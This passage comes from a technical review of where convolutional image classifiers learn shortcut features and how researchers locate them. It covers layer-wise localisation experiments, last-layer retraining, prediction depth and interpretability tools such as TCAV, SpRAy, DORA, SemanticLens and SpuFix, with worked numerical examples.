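Klindt and colleagues found some directions in convolutional networks that were more interpretable than single units, as measured by the similarity index described in the previous section. In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with 560 participants to compare single units with directions learned by a method that, like a sparse autoencoder, describes a layer with a few active features at a time. Participants found the learned directions easier to interpret, and the advantage was greatest in the deepest layers. The learned directions also contributed more to the network's decisions.

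This is better evidence than a researcher's own labels, and it conflicts with the claim that units are always the best place to look for features. But it cannot establish superposition. People would also find the learned directions clearer if a layer had exactly as many features as units but stored them along rotated axes, or if late units had grown too broad, as Cammarata suggests, and the learned directions happened to be narrower.

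### Evidence that would decide between the explanations

Superposition and recursive generalisation can both produce a unit whose top images look unrelated, so more pictures of that kind will not settle the matter. Their predictions differ elsewhere:

| What to measure | If superposition is the cause | If recursive generalisation is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| How often a unit's features appear together | Rarely, because they would interfere | Often, in many cases, because they are related |
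| How the unit develops in training | Unrelated features can join without steps between them | Each addition grows out of an earlier feature |
| What later units do with it | Some recover one feature from a combination of units | They use the broad feature as it stands |

The co-occurrence test is probably the easiest to run. Under superposition, features that share a unit should rarely appear in the same image, because they would interfere with each other. Under recursive generalisation, they should often appear together, like a dog and flowers in photographs of dogs in rapeseed fields, because this is why they end up in the same unit. Researchers could take the pairs of features that PURE finds within single units of a late layer and compare how often they occur together with the rate for random pairs of features from the same layer.

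Explanations based on a unit's training history need more care, because an observer can connect almost any two things through enough intermediate steps, and a chain from rapeseed to broccoli is already fairly long. Researchers could guard against this by giving judges a mix of real pairs from polysemantic units and random pairs, without telling them which is which, and asking for the most convincing link between the two things in each pair. If the links for random pairs are just as convincing, the links provide little evidence about the network. Researchers could then use saved copies of the network from different points in training to check whether the proposed steps happened in the proposed order.

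## In which layers are shortcuts learned?

A network learns a shortcut when several cues predict the labels and training favours the wrong one. This is hard to observe in photographs, because an object's colour, texture and shape tend to vary together. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images in which the three vary independently. Each image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures, at a random position and angle. The dataset has 100 versions of every combination, or 100,000 images in total.

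### Why the easier cue wins

Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify images by colour, shape or texture, then used linear probes to test which of these properties could be decoded from the upper layers. They ran the same probes on untrained versions of both networks, which had random weights. In both, colour was the easiest property to decode, followed by shape and then texture. A probe could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of the untrained AlexNet.

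Training a network on one property made that property easier for probes to decode, unless they could already decode it perfectly. The other two properties became harder to decode, though probes still did better than chance.

In another experiment, two properties each predicted the label perfectly, but after training one was always much easier to decode from the network than the other. Colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. The less decodable property sometimes became harder to decode than it had been before training, as shape did in AlexNet's last convolutional layer when colour predicted the label equally well.

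The order probably depends on the images, which here had simple shapes and very fine textures. Networks trained on ImageNet, by contrast, often classify images by texture when it conflicts with shape.

A network can rely more on an easy feature than on a harder one that predicts the label more reliably. Hermann and Lampinen tested this with a small, non-convolutional network and lists of ones and zeros instead of images. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature, but the hard one required checking whether exactly one of two inputs was on. When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time and the hard one 90%, the network relied more on the easy one. The hard feature then became difficult to recover from the last hidden layer, even with a nonlinear decoder.

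Networks also tend to learn the easy feature first. When the easy feature matched the label only 65% of the time, the network learned it early in training and then shifted towards the hard one. In Li and colleagues' experiments with coloured digits, the network likewise learned colour quickly, and the digit came to dominate only later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the shortcut, while training on smaller batches weakened it.

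*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proves that, in a two-layer network, a shortcut with little noise relative to its signal dominates the output early in training. But cues learned early in training are not necessarily learned in the early layers. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) warns that researchers often treat the two as interchangeable, although the relationship is probably more complicated.

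### Training two networks in parallel

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much different layers contribute to the mistakes a shortcut causes. They built networks in which some layers had learned from images with a shortcut and others from images without one:

1. Start two copies of a network with the same weights, and divide each into six blocks of consecutive layers.
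2. Choose which blocks the copies will share.
3. At each training step, give the first copy a batch of clean images and the second copy a skewed version of the same batch, in which the shortcut predicts the label.
4. Update both copies, then replace the second copy's shared blocks with those of the first.

The second copy ends up with some blocks trained on clean images and others on skewed ones. The roles can also be reversed, so the shared blocks come from the skewed network. Because the copies train together, each block can adapt gradually to its neighbours, and every block gets the same amount of training.

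The researchers used three datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut in the skewed images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Recognise ten kinds of animal and vehicle | A handwritten digit in the top left corner indicates the category |
| Waterbirds | Tell landbirds from waterbirds | Landbirds appear on land and waterbirds on water |
| CelebA | Tell blond hair from other hair | The blond people are women and the others are men |

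The clean versions also contain digits, backgrounds and people of both sexes, but these don't predict the label. The researchers replaced 127 out of every 128 clean images with skewed ones in the "common" version of each skew, and 15 out of every 16 in the "rare" version.

Let $E(x,y)$ be a network's error on clean test images when its early blocks learned from data $x$ and its later blocks from data $y$, where $C$ means clean and $S$ means skewed. The error added by the shortcut is $E(S,S)-E(C,C)$, which can be split in two ways:

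$$\underbrace{E(S,S)-E(C,S)}_{\text{encoding}}+\underbrace{E(C,S)-E(C,C)}_{\text{underuse}}$$

$$\underbrace{E(S,S)-E(S,C)}_{\text{amplification}}+\underbrace{E(S,C)-E(C,C)}_{\text{forgetting}}$$

Encoding is the error that disappears when the early blocks learn from clean data while the later blocks still learn from skewed data. It measures how much the early blocks lead the rest of the network to use the shortcut. Underuse is the error that remains, which occurs because the later blocks make too little use of the core features that the early blocks supply.

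Forgetting is the error that remains when the early blocks are trained on skewed data but the later blocks are trained on clean data. Clean data favours using the core features, so any extra error suggests that the early blocks no longer encode them properly. Amplification is the part of the error that training the later blocks on clean data removes.

### The watermark in VGG-11

The researchers fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16. Block 0 is its first convolutional layer, blocks 1 to 4 contain the other seven, and block 5 is the final linear classifier. With a strong watermark and the common skew, error on clean test images rose from 7.2% to 52.4%.

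The table shows the approximate error, calculated from the published percentages, as more of the early blocks switch from one kind of training to the other.

| Early blocks | Early blocks clean, the rest skewed | Early blocks skewed, the rest clean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 7% |
| 0 and 1 | 52% | 7% |
| 0 to 2 | 44% | 8% |
| 0 to 3 | 11% | 9% |
| 0 to 4 | 7% | 18% |
| All | 7% | 52% |

In the middle column, most of the improvement comes when block 3 also learns from clean data. That block adds 72.3% of the encoding effect, or about 33 points of error. In the right-hand column, the error stays low until block 4 learns from skewed data, and most of the damage comes with the final layer. The final layer adds 75.7% of the forgetting effect, so training that layer alone on clean data leaves an error of

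$$7.2 + (1-0.757)\times 45.2 \approx 18\%$$

"Forgetting" is a slightly misleading name for what the final layer does, because that layer only weights the features it receives. In the second decomposition, the same 75.7% is also the final layer's amplification of the shortcut. The loss of core features in the convolutional blocks accounts for the other 11 points, nearly all of them from block 4.

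Tsoy and Konstantinov also tested the networks on images in which the digit always indicated the right category. The fully skewed network was wrong only 0.3% of the time. A network whose blocks 0 to 2 were trained on clean data did just as well, so those blocks still passed on the digit even though it had been useless in their training. The error rose to 2.4% with blocks 0 to 3 clean. With blocks 0 to 4 clean, it was 7.2%, the same as for the fully clean network, so the final layer apparently no longer received the digit in a form it could use.

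The size of the digit may help explain why block 3 matters so much. The digit is 10 pixels wide in a 32-pixel-wide photograph, so it is about 70 pixels wide when the photograph is enlarged to 224. By the formula given earlier, VGG-11's receptive field is 30 pixels wide at the end of block 2 and 70 at the end of block 3, so block 3 is the first that can cover the whole digit. Size cannot be the full explanation, though, because block 4 added the most to encoding (51.9%) when the researchers trained the same network from scratch.

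### Which blocks encode other shortcuts?

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mainly encode shortcuts and deep layers mainly forget core features. "Shallow" is relative here, because encoding in the convolutional networks mostly peaks in blocks 3 and 4, the last two before the final classifier. For the common skew, the table shows which block added the most to encoding in each fine-tuned network.

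| Network | Watermark | Bird background | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | Block 3 (72.3%) | Block 3 (51.6%) | Block 4 (60.0%) |
| ResNet-18 | Block 3 (45.6%) | Block 4 (35.4%) | Block 4 (64.5%) |
| ConvNeXt-T | Block 3 (67.6%) | Block 3 (62.4%) | Block 4 (59.4%) |

"Shallow" better describes the vision transformer they tested, where blocks 1 and 2 together added about 80% of the encoding effect for the watermark.

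All three convolutional networks encode the shortcut in the hair-colour dataset in later layers than the watermark. That shortcut is the person's sex, which probably depends on a more complex combination of features than a digit does. Forgetting varies less in where it occurs, and the final layer added between 67% and 88% of the effect in these nine cases.

These percentages depend on adding blocks in order from the input, so they do not measure each block's separate effect. The researchers therefore also changed one block at a time. In VGG-11 with the watermark, training only block 3 on clean data removed 53.0% of the added error. Training only the final layer on skewed data produced 0.3% of the added error, because the earlier blocks could adapt to that layer while learning from clean images. No single block accounted for the whole effect in any of the networks.

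Training one block on clean data can even increase error. In the hair-colour task, training block 4 on clean data raised VGG-11's error from 21.3% to 32.5%. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that this block was poorly suited to carrying the shortcut, so the surrounding blocks mixed the shortcut with core features and damaged those features. A remedy aimed at one layer therefore has to account for the dataset and the rest of the network.

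### Retraining only the last layer

If the final layer causes most of the damage, replacing it should repair most of the damage. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on networks that had already learned a shortcut:

1. Train a network on the skewed data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the final layer and freeze the rest.
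3. Collect a small set of images in which the shortcut does not predict the label.
4. Train a new final layer on these images.

They measured accuracy on the worst-performing group, the combination of label and shortcut that the network classified least accurately. In the standard Waterbirds training set, only 240 of the 4,795 birds appear against the "wrong" background, so a network can do well on average while failing on these birds.

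| ResNet-50 | Worst group, original | Worst group, new last layer | Average, original | Average, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird backgrounds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

Average accuracy fell because the researchers weighted the groups by how common they were in training, when the shortcut was usually right.

The frozen layers must have retained good information about the birds, since the new final layer had no other source. In a simpler test that also supports this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on birds whose backgrounds always matched their labels, then tested it on every combination of bird and background. Accuracy for the worst group was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 94% without any retraining. A network trained only on birds with grey backgrounds reached 95.5%.

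ImageNet pretraining could account for some of this, because ImageNet includes many kinds of bird. To rule that out, the researchers trained a ResNet-20 from scratch on images with a handwritten digit in the top half, which served as the shortcut, and a second picture in the bottom half, which served as the core feature. When both predicted the label perfectly, the network relied entirely on the digit and scored 0% on its worst group. Yet a linear classifier trained on the last convolutional layer could still identify the core feature accurately if it was another digit or an item of clothing, though it did much less well with photographs of cars and trucks. When the digit predicted the label correctly only 99% of the time, the classifier could identify the cars and trucks accurately too.

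These results fit the watermark experiment, in which a clean final layer removed about three-quarters of VGG-11's added error. They are also compatible with Hermann and Lampinen's finding, because a cue that the network relies on less can become harder to decode without disappearing. Suppression was severe when the shortcut was perfectly reliable and much easier than the core feature. A few exceptions to the shortcut in the training data seem enough to keep the core feature available.

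Last-layer retraining has less effect on the balance between texture and shape. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on stylised images, which raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such images gave 81%, so for this cue much of the difference depends on the earlier layers.

### Prediction depth

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, looked for shortcuts by measuring how early a network's answer becomes readable. At each layer, a nearest-neighbour classifier compares an image's activations with those of training images and guesses the label. The prediction depth is the first layer after which the guess no longer changes:

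$$\mathrm{PD}(x)=\min\{k : g_k(x)=g_i(x)\ \text{for all } i>k\}$$

where $g_k(x)$ is the guess at layer $k$. If the guesses at six successive layers are 3, 8, 3, 3, 3 and 3, the prediction depth is 3. The answer does not have to be right.

Murali and colleagues argue that a shortcut is harmful only if it is easier for the network than the core feature. They tested this with a ResNet-18 and two-part images like those in the ResNet-20 experiment, again with the shortcut in the top half. They ranked the kinds of picture by average prediction depth, given in brackets, then measured accuracy with the top half blank, where guessing would give 50%.

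| Core feature | Accuracy after training with a harder shortcut | Accuracy after training with an easier shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | Photographs (6.8): 99.0% | Digits (2.2): 50.8% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Photographs (6.8): 98.3% | Digits (2.2): 50.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | Photographs (6.8): 99.5% | Characters marked with a white patch (1.1): 68.8% |

The network ignored the harder shortcuts and relied on the easier ones. In the last case, accuracy varied widely between training runs. The low scores do not prove that the network failed to learn the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a blank half can act as a cue, because it looks more like a 1 than a 0. Their linear classifier also recovered the clothing from a network that followed the digit.

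In a second experiment, each image showed one of ten Japanese characters and had a white patch whose position identified the character. VGG-16's average prediction depth was 1.06 with the patch and 5.25 without it. The network trained with the patch classified about 8% of the original characters correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

A real shortcut produced a smaller difference. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the condition. In DenseNet-121, which has 121 layers, the average prediction depth was 53.4 for a dataset in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75.3 for one in which none did. The network was also better at telling patients from healthy people when the patients had drains, ranking a random patient above a random healthy person 94% of the time, compared with 74% without drains.

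An unusually low prediction depth on a task that should be difficult is a warning that the network may have learned a shortcut. In all the shortcut datasets that Murali and colleagues tested, this warning appeared within two passes through the training data. But some tasks are easy, and ordinary handwritten digits have a low prediction depth without any shortcut.

Prediction depth also cannot show which layers learned the shortcut, because it identifies only where an answer becomes readable. A white patch in a fixed place is so conspicuous that a nearest-neighbour classifier could probably use it in the raw pixels, which is why prediction depth can point to the first layer. The parallel-training experiments point to blocks 3 and 4 because they identify where learning from skewed data changes the final error. In VGG-11, even early blocks trained on clean images passed on the watermark.

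### Medical images with known shortcuts

The type of shortcut also affects how early in the network it becomes readable. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) added artificial shortcuts to chest X-rays and trained a ResNet-18 to detect collapsed lungs. One shortcut was faint noise over the whole image, like the traces a particular scanner might leave. Others were small squares, in a fixed or random place, representing hospital tags and medical devices.

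Boland and colleagues put a linear probe on each layer and measured its confidence as the distance of its predicted probability from 0.5. Compared with a network trained on the original X-rays, the network trained with noise was extremely overconfident from the earliest layers, while the network trained with squares became very overconfident only in later layers. The researchers attribute this difference to the noise being a simpler feature that needs little processing.

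The probes may exaggerate the difference because they average each channel over all positions. Averaging preserves a signal that covers the whole image but dilutes one confined to a small square. Random filters might also be enough to make the noise readable.

Boland and colleagues then tried to prevent the shortcut by making the network (the student) imitate a second network (the teacher) trained on a small set of X-rays without the shortcut. Matching the teacher's predictions at several depths worked better than matching only its final output. The researchers measured the gap in detection rates between patients whose X-rays fitted the shortcut and patients whose X-rays contradicted it. When the shortcut was right 95% of the time in training, imitation reduced the gap from 0.91 to 0.09 for squares in a fixed place, but only from 0.94 to 0.37 for noise. This result is compatible with the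 success of last-layer retraining, which reuses existing features, because the teacher shaped the student's features during training.

Synthetic brain scans let researchers choose exactly where the disease and the shortcut appear. *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* (2023) describes how to make them by deforming an average brain. One local deformation represents the disease, another represents the shortcut, or bias, and changes to the whole brain represent differences between people. The shortcut can be next to the diseased region or in the opposite hemisphere.

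*Where, why, and how is bias learned in medical image analysis models?* (2024) used synthetic brain scans with known effects to measure how strongly each layer of a convolutional network encoded biases in brightness and brain shape. The network encoded the biases throughout its layers, but stronger encoding did not necessarily mean that it used them as shortcuts. When several biases were present, those in brightness affected shortcut learning more than those in shape. Hermann and Lampinen similarly found that colour takes precedence over shape, although here brightness may not have been the easier cue for an untrained network.

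*SpurAudio* (2026) found a similar spread across layers in networks that learn to recognise new categories of sound from one or five examples, with background noise as the shortcut. It compared accuracy when the backgrounds matched those in the examples with accuracy when they did not. In a small convolutional network, the gap was 5 to 10 points at every layer. In a 12-layer ResNet given five examples, it was 5 to 8 points from the first block and about 10 at the end. The gap at the first block may reflect the background already present in the recording rather than what training added. The increase with depth is better evidence of learning, and it is consistent with the parallel-training experiments, in which the later convolutional blocks contributed most to encoding.

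## How can a shortcut feature be located in a trained network?

In most experiments on where networks learn shortcuts, researchers knew the shortcut in advance and could compare the network with one trained on cleaner data. Someone who receives a trained network usually doesn't know the shortcut and has no such network for comparison. Ordinary test accuracy does little to reveal the shortcut, because test images often contain the same misleading correlations as the training images (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026).

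Locating a shortcut feature is much easier for someone who already suspects a particular cue, because they can collect examples of it and test how the network responds. Someone with no cue in mind first has to find candidates.

### Testing a suspected cue

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, extended the linear probe to test whether a class score depends on a cue. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), has four steps:

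1. Collect images that contain the cue, such as photographs of water, and a set of random images.
2. Record one layer's activations for both sets and train a linear classifier to tell them apart.
3. Take the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the images with the cue. This is the concept activation vector, $v$.
4. For each image of a class, such as "waterbird", calculate how the class score would change if the layer's activations moved slightly along $v$.

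If $f(x)$ is the layer's activations for image $x$ and $h_k$ is the score that later layers compute for class $k$, the sensitivity is

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S(x)$ is positive.

Suppose a layer has one unit for water and one for webbed feet. Many of the water photographs also show ducks, so the fitted direction is (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0). Four waterbird images give these results:

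| Image | Gradient of the class score | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.2 |
| 2 | (3, −2) | 1.2 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | 0.2 |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −0.2 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. A sensitivity of 0.2 counts as much as one of 2.2, so the TCAV score measures how often the cue raises the class score, not by how much. The ducks also distort the test, because an image with a gradient of (0, 1), whose class score depends only on feet, would have a sensitivity of 0.6 and count as evidence that the network uses water.

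A direction fitted to real images can also capture features that often appear with the intended concept. Kim and colleagues fitted a direction to pictures of chief executives and used it to rank photographs of stripes. The top three showed pinstripes, a common pattern on business suits.

Even a random set of images produces a direction. The researchers therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and discard directions whose scores do not differ significantly from 0.5. In GoogLeNet's mixed4a layer, this check removed a "dotted" direction that had seemed important for recognising zebras.

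The layer tested affects the result. Classifiers for colours were accurate throughout the network, while those for objects became more accurate with depth, so a test in an early layer could miss a shortcut that consists of an object. In GoogLeNet, stripes influenced the zebra score in earlier layers, whereas the influence of people's race on the "ping-pong ball" score grew towards the output.

At the last layer before the classifier, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient is the same for every image. Every image then has the same sensitivity to a given direction, and the TCAV score for that direction can only be 0 or 1. It is safer to test several layers and report the result for each.

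To check TCAV against a known answer, the researchers trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varying how often the captions were right. They then tested the networks without captions to see which cue each had used. For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture, even when the caption was always right. For cucumbers, some relied on the caption and others on the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched these results.

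Fifty people used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the class score, to judge which of two cues was more important. They chose correctly only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

### Grouping images by the reasons for their labels

To find shortcuts that nobody suspects, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, look for groups of images that a classifier labels for different reasons. They begin with a relevance map for each image, which divides the class score among the pixels. Working backwards from the output, each unit passes its relevance to its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

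$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer. If unit $j$ has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive relevances of 6 and 2. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) then shrinks the relevance maps to a common size, clusters them and presents the most distinct clusters to a person.

SpRAy found four clusters among the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One cluster focused on horses and riders, and another on hurdles and other surroundings. The other two focused on a source tag in the corner, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Removing the tag greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse".

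The classifier in this example was an older type based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the statistics of local image features, rather than a convolutional network. A convolutional network fine-tuned on the same photographs relied mainly on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected its predictions.

That network also used border padding to recognise aeroplanes, a shortcut the researchers had missed when they inspected relevance maps for all 20 categories by hand. The network needed square inputs, so the photographs were padded along their borders, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. SpRAy found a cluster of aeroplane images in which the network relied on this padding, and changing it strongly affected the output.

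A relevance map shows where the evidence is, but not what kind. It highlights a red digit whether the network classifies it by colour or by shape. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) write in *DORA* that SpRAy needs a lot of human supervision and may miss artefacts whose shape or position varies. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) made large collections easier to inspect by plotting the results in two dimensions, so that people can see groups of images.

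### Reviewing what contributes most to each class

Relevance clustering locates a cue in the image, while *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) looks for it inside the network, among the units of ResNet-50's penultimate layer. It measures a unit's importance to a class by multiplying the unit's average activation for that class by its weight in the final classifier. A unit with an average activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to the class score.

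The layer has 2,048 units, too many to inspect for every class, so they selected the five most important for each of 232 ImageNet classes. They used a network trained to resist adversarial changes because its units tend to respond to things people can recognise.

For each unit, five online workers saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of the active regions, and versions of the images altered to strengthen the activation. The altered versions helped when a heatmap was ambiguous. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, but the altered image showed that the unit responded to the wires.

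The workers judged whether each feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. For 160 of the 1,160 unit-class pairs (14%), most workers placed the feature outside the main object. At least one such feature appeared in 93 of the 232 classes (40%). These shares may not apply to the rest of ImageNet, because the researchers chose classes with especially high or low accuracy. A feature outside the main object is only a candidate shortcut, since it may be a reliable clue.

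A second study found that judgements based on only five images were 95% accurate when extended to the 65 images of the class that activated each unit most.

Reviewing single units can miss a feature that is spread across several. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, found that the top five units for "hummingbird" represented similar things, and none revealed the bird feeders in many of the photographs. Their alternative looks for combinations of units:

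1. For each training image of a class, multiply every penultimate-layer activation by its weight for that class.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the directions along which these products vary most between the images.
3. Calculate how much each direction, or component, contributes to the class score.

The score for class $k$ is then

$$f_k(x) = c_k + \sum_l \alpha_{k,l}(x)$$

where $\alpha_{k,l}$ is the contribution of component $l$ and $c_k$ is constant for the class. A hummingbird score of 12 might consist of a constant 5, 3 from the bird and 4 from the feeder.

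For each of the 1,000 classes, Neuhaus and colleagues made feature visualisations for the 128 components that varied most. They kept the ten whose visualisations the network most confidently assigned to the class. One researcher reviewed these in about 13 hours, and a second removed doubtful cases, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes. One was the bird feeder, which is clearly visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images. Others were graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus leaves for koalas.

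An extended search with the single-unit method had found more features, 630 in 357 classes, but its criteria were looser. Neuhaus and colleagues accepted a component only if its visualisation showed mainly something other than the object and the network still confidently predicted the class.

Both searches examine only the penultimate layer, where a feature's contribution to the class is easy to calculate. They cannot show in which layer the feature first forms, and the parallel-training experiments suggest that much of the encoding happens in earlier layers.

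### Finding candidates automatically

DORA reduces human review by looking for units that differ from the rest of their layer. Bykov and colleagues reason that artefacts such as watermarks are out of place among animals and everyday objects, so the units that detect them should be outliers.

To compare two units, they collect the images that activate each one most and record the average activation of both units on each set. This produces two vectors, $r_{ij}$ for the first unit's images and $r_{ji}$ for the second's, and the distance between the units is

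$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1-\cos(r_{ij},\,r_{ji})}{2}}$$

If two units each have an activation of 10 on their own images and 1 on each other's, their vectors are (10, 1) and (1, 10) and the distance between them is 0.63. If the activation on each other's images is 8 instead, the distance is only 0.11. A standard outlier-detection algorithm then finds the units that are far from most others.

DORA can use synthetic images, so it can work without the training data. This helps when the available photographs lack the feature. For example, feature visualisation revealed that one unit in CLIP's ResNet-50 responds to *Star Wars*, which ImageNet photographs did not reveal.

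Bykov and colleagues tested DORA on a ResNet-18 trained to recognise 200 kinds of object and ten handwritten digits, treating the ten digit outputs as the outliers to find. Averaged over five detection algorithms, the probability that a digit output ranked as more unusual than an object output was 0.90 when DORA used real images and 0.89 when it used synthetic ones. With a distance based on ordinary correlation, the probability was 0.80. In ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121 networks trained on ImageNet, DORA found outlying units that seem to detect Chinese and Latin text in watermarks.

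Digits are very different from photographs, so this was an easy test. A unit that detects grass or water would probably not stand out in a layer full of natural features, even if the network used it as a shortcut. An outlier may also be a legitimate but unusual feature. Polysemantic units are another problem because the method averages over images that may show unrelated things.

SemanticLens searches for units by meaning instead. It compares the embedding of a text or picture with the embeddings of the images that activate each unit most strongly, so a user can type "watermark" and get the units that match best.

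To audit a network with SemanticLens, the user lists valid and suspicious features for a class. The method compares each unit with both lists and estimates how much the unit contributes to the class score. Units that match neither list must be inspected by hand, which may reveal features the user did not list. The method could also audit the features of a sparse autoencoder.

Dreyer and colleagues audited the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 for the class "ox". Some important units matched curved horns or short, rough fur, but others matched palm trees, carts and Indian people. Many of the training photographs probably show oxen at work on farms. All 26 other ImageNet classes that the team audited also depended partly on spurious or background features, such as snow for shovels and children for screwdrivers. Like other methods that rely on CLIP, these audits can misidentify a unit that detects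 a shape as one that detects objects with that shape.

### Confirming that the network uses a candidate

Adding the cue to an image is a more direct test of whether the network uses it than finding a unit that matches it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) add the cue to images that the network does not assign to the shortcut's class. Their score is the share of these images that the network then assigns to that class. If adding a hospital tag moves 90 out of 100 such images into the tag's class, the score is 0.9.

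Another test is to damage the cue and measure how much accuracy falls. Singla and Feizi added noise to image regions containing either core or spurious features, then tested standard networks. For the class "drake", damaging any of the spurious features lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while damaging any of the core features lowered it by less than 5%. Across all the classes, the two kinds of damage showed no significant difference in their effect on the accuracy of four standard networks.

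Edited images have weaknesses, however. Noisy images, like greyscale ones, are unfamiliar to the network. Covering only the object leaves its outline visible, and covering a rectangle around it may hide much of the scene. Neuhaus and colleagues avoided these problems by searching for real photographs that contain the suspected shortcut but not the object. Four ImageNet networks labelled photographs of bird feeders as hummingbirds, including some in which the only animals were bees, which have their own ImageNet class.

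They then built a test set called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 such photographs for each of 100 features. They kept only photographs that at least two of four chosen networks misclassified in the expected way, so the set can show that the failures exist but not how often a bird feeder causes one.

Testing one cue at a time can also miss a shortcut. Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures containing a palm tree, a cart or an Indian person, but no ox. The network's "ox" scores for these pictures were almost always lower than for real photographs of oxen. But when a picture contained all three cues, "ox" was among the network's five best guesses more than half the time.

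These image tests help check whether a unit's label is right, which ablation cannot show. A test set like the birds on "wrong" backgrounds can then measure how many mistakes the shortcut causes.

### Removing the feature and keeping the rest

If researchers have located a shortcut correctly, removing it should stop the network from using it without damaging anything else. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* combines relevance clustering with a correction method that, according to Bykov and colleagues, can suppress the effects of artefacts. One way to make such a correction is to remove the artefact's direction from a layer:

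$$a' = a - \big[(a-m)\cdot v\big]\,v$$

Here $a$ is the layer's activations, $v$ is a concept activation vector of length 1, and $m$ is the average activation for images without the artefact. The correction gives every image's activations the same value along $v$ and leaves them unchanged in all directions perpendicular to $v$.

The correction also changes other features that overlap with $v$. In the waterbird example, the direction for water was (0.8, 0.6) because it partly captured webbed feet. Suppose $m$ is zero and an image shows webbed feet but no water, with activations of (0, 5). The correction changes them to (−2.4, 3.2). The activation for feet falls by over a third, and the water unit becomes negative, which is impossible after ReLU. A cleaner set of water photographs would reduce the damage, but no choice of photographs can avoid it completely if the network itself stores water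 and feet in overlapping directions.

Neuhaus and colleagues limit the side effects by changing only the affected class's score. Their method, SpuFix, subtracts a spurious component's contribution to that score when the contribution is positive. In the hummingbird example, removing the feeder component's contribution of 4 lowers the score from 12 to 8. To apply SpuFix to another network, they find the direction in that network whose activity best matches the original component's activity across the training images.

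The table shows the effect on ImageNet accuracy and on the Spurious ImageNet score. The latter is the probability that a network assigns higher confidence to a real image of the class than to a photograph with only the spurious feature, so 1 is ideal.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spurious ImageNet before | Spurious ImageNet after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used for the search | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
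| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on a larger ImageNet | 87.0% | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |

Neuhaus and colleagues consider some of the first network's loss of accuracy harmless. In some test images of balance beams and hockey pucks, cropping has removed the object, so the network could classify the image correctly only by using the object's surroundings. The correction helped the ConvNeXt networks much less. They had less room to improve, but their scores were still well below 1, so the matched directions probably captured only part of each shortcut.

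Dreyer and colleagues had a similar difficulty with a VGG-16 trained to detect melanoma, a type of skin cancer. SemanticLens identified units that responded to plasters, rulers and reddish skin, none of which should affect the diagnosis. Switching off 40 of the 512 units in the penultimate layer slightly improved accuracy on images without these artefacts. But adding a red tint still lowered accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20%.

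Retraining worked much better than pruning. The researchers removed the training photographs that contained the artefacts and added artificial artefacts at random, so that artefacts no longer predicted the diagnosis. The failure of pruning suggests that the labelled units carried only part of the shortcut. Redness in particular could be spread over many units, each too weakly related to it to receive the label.

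### Can explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects?
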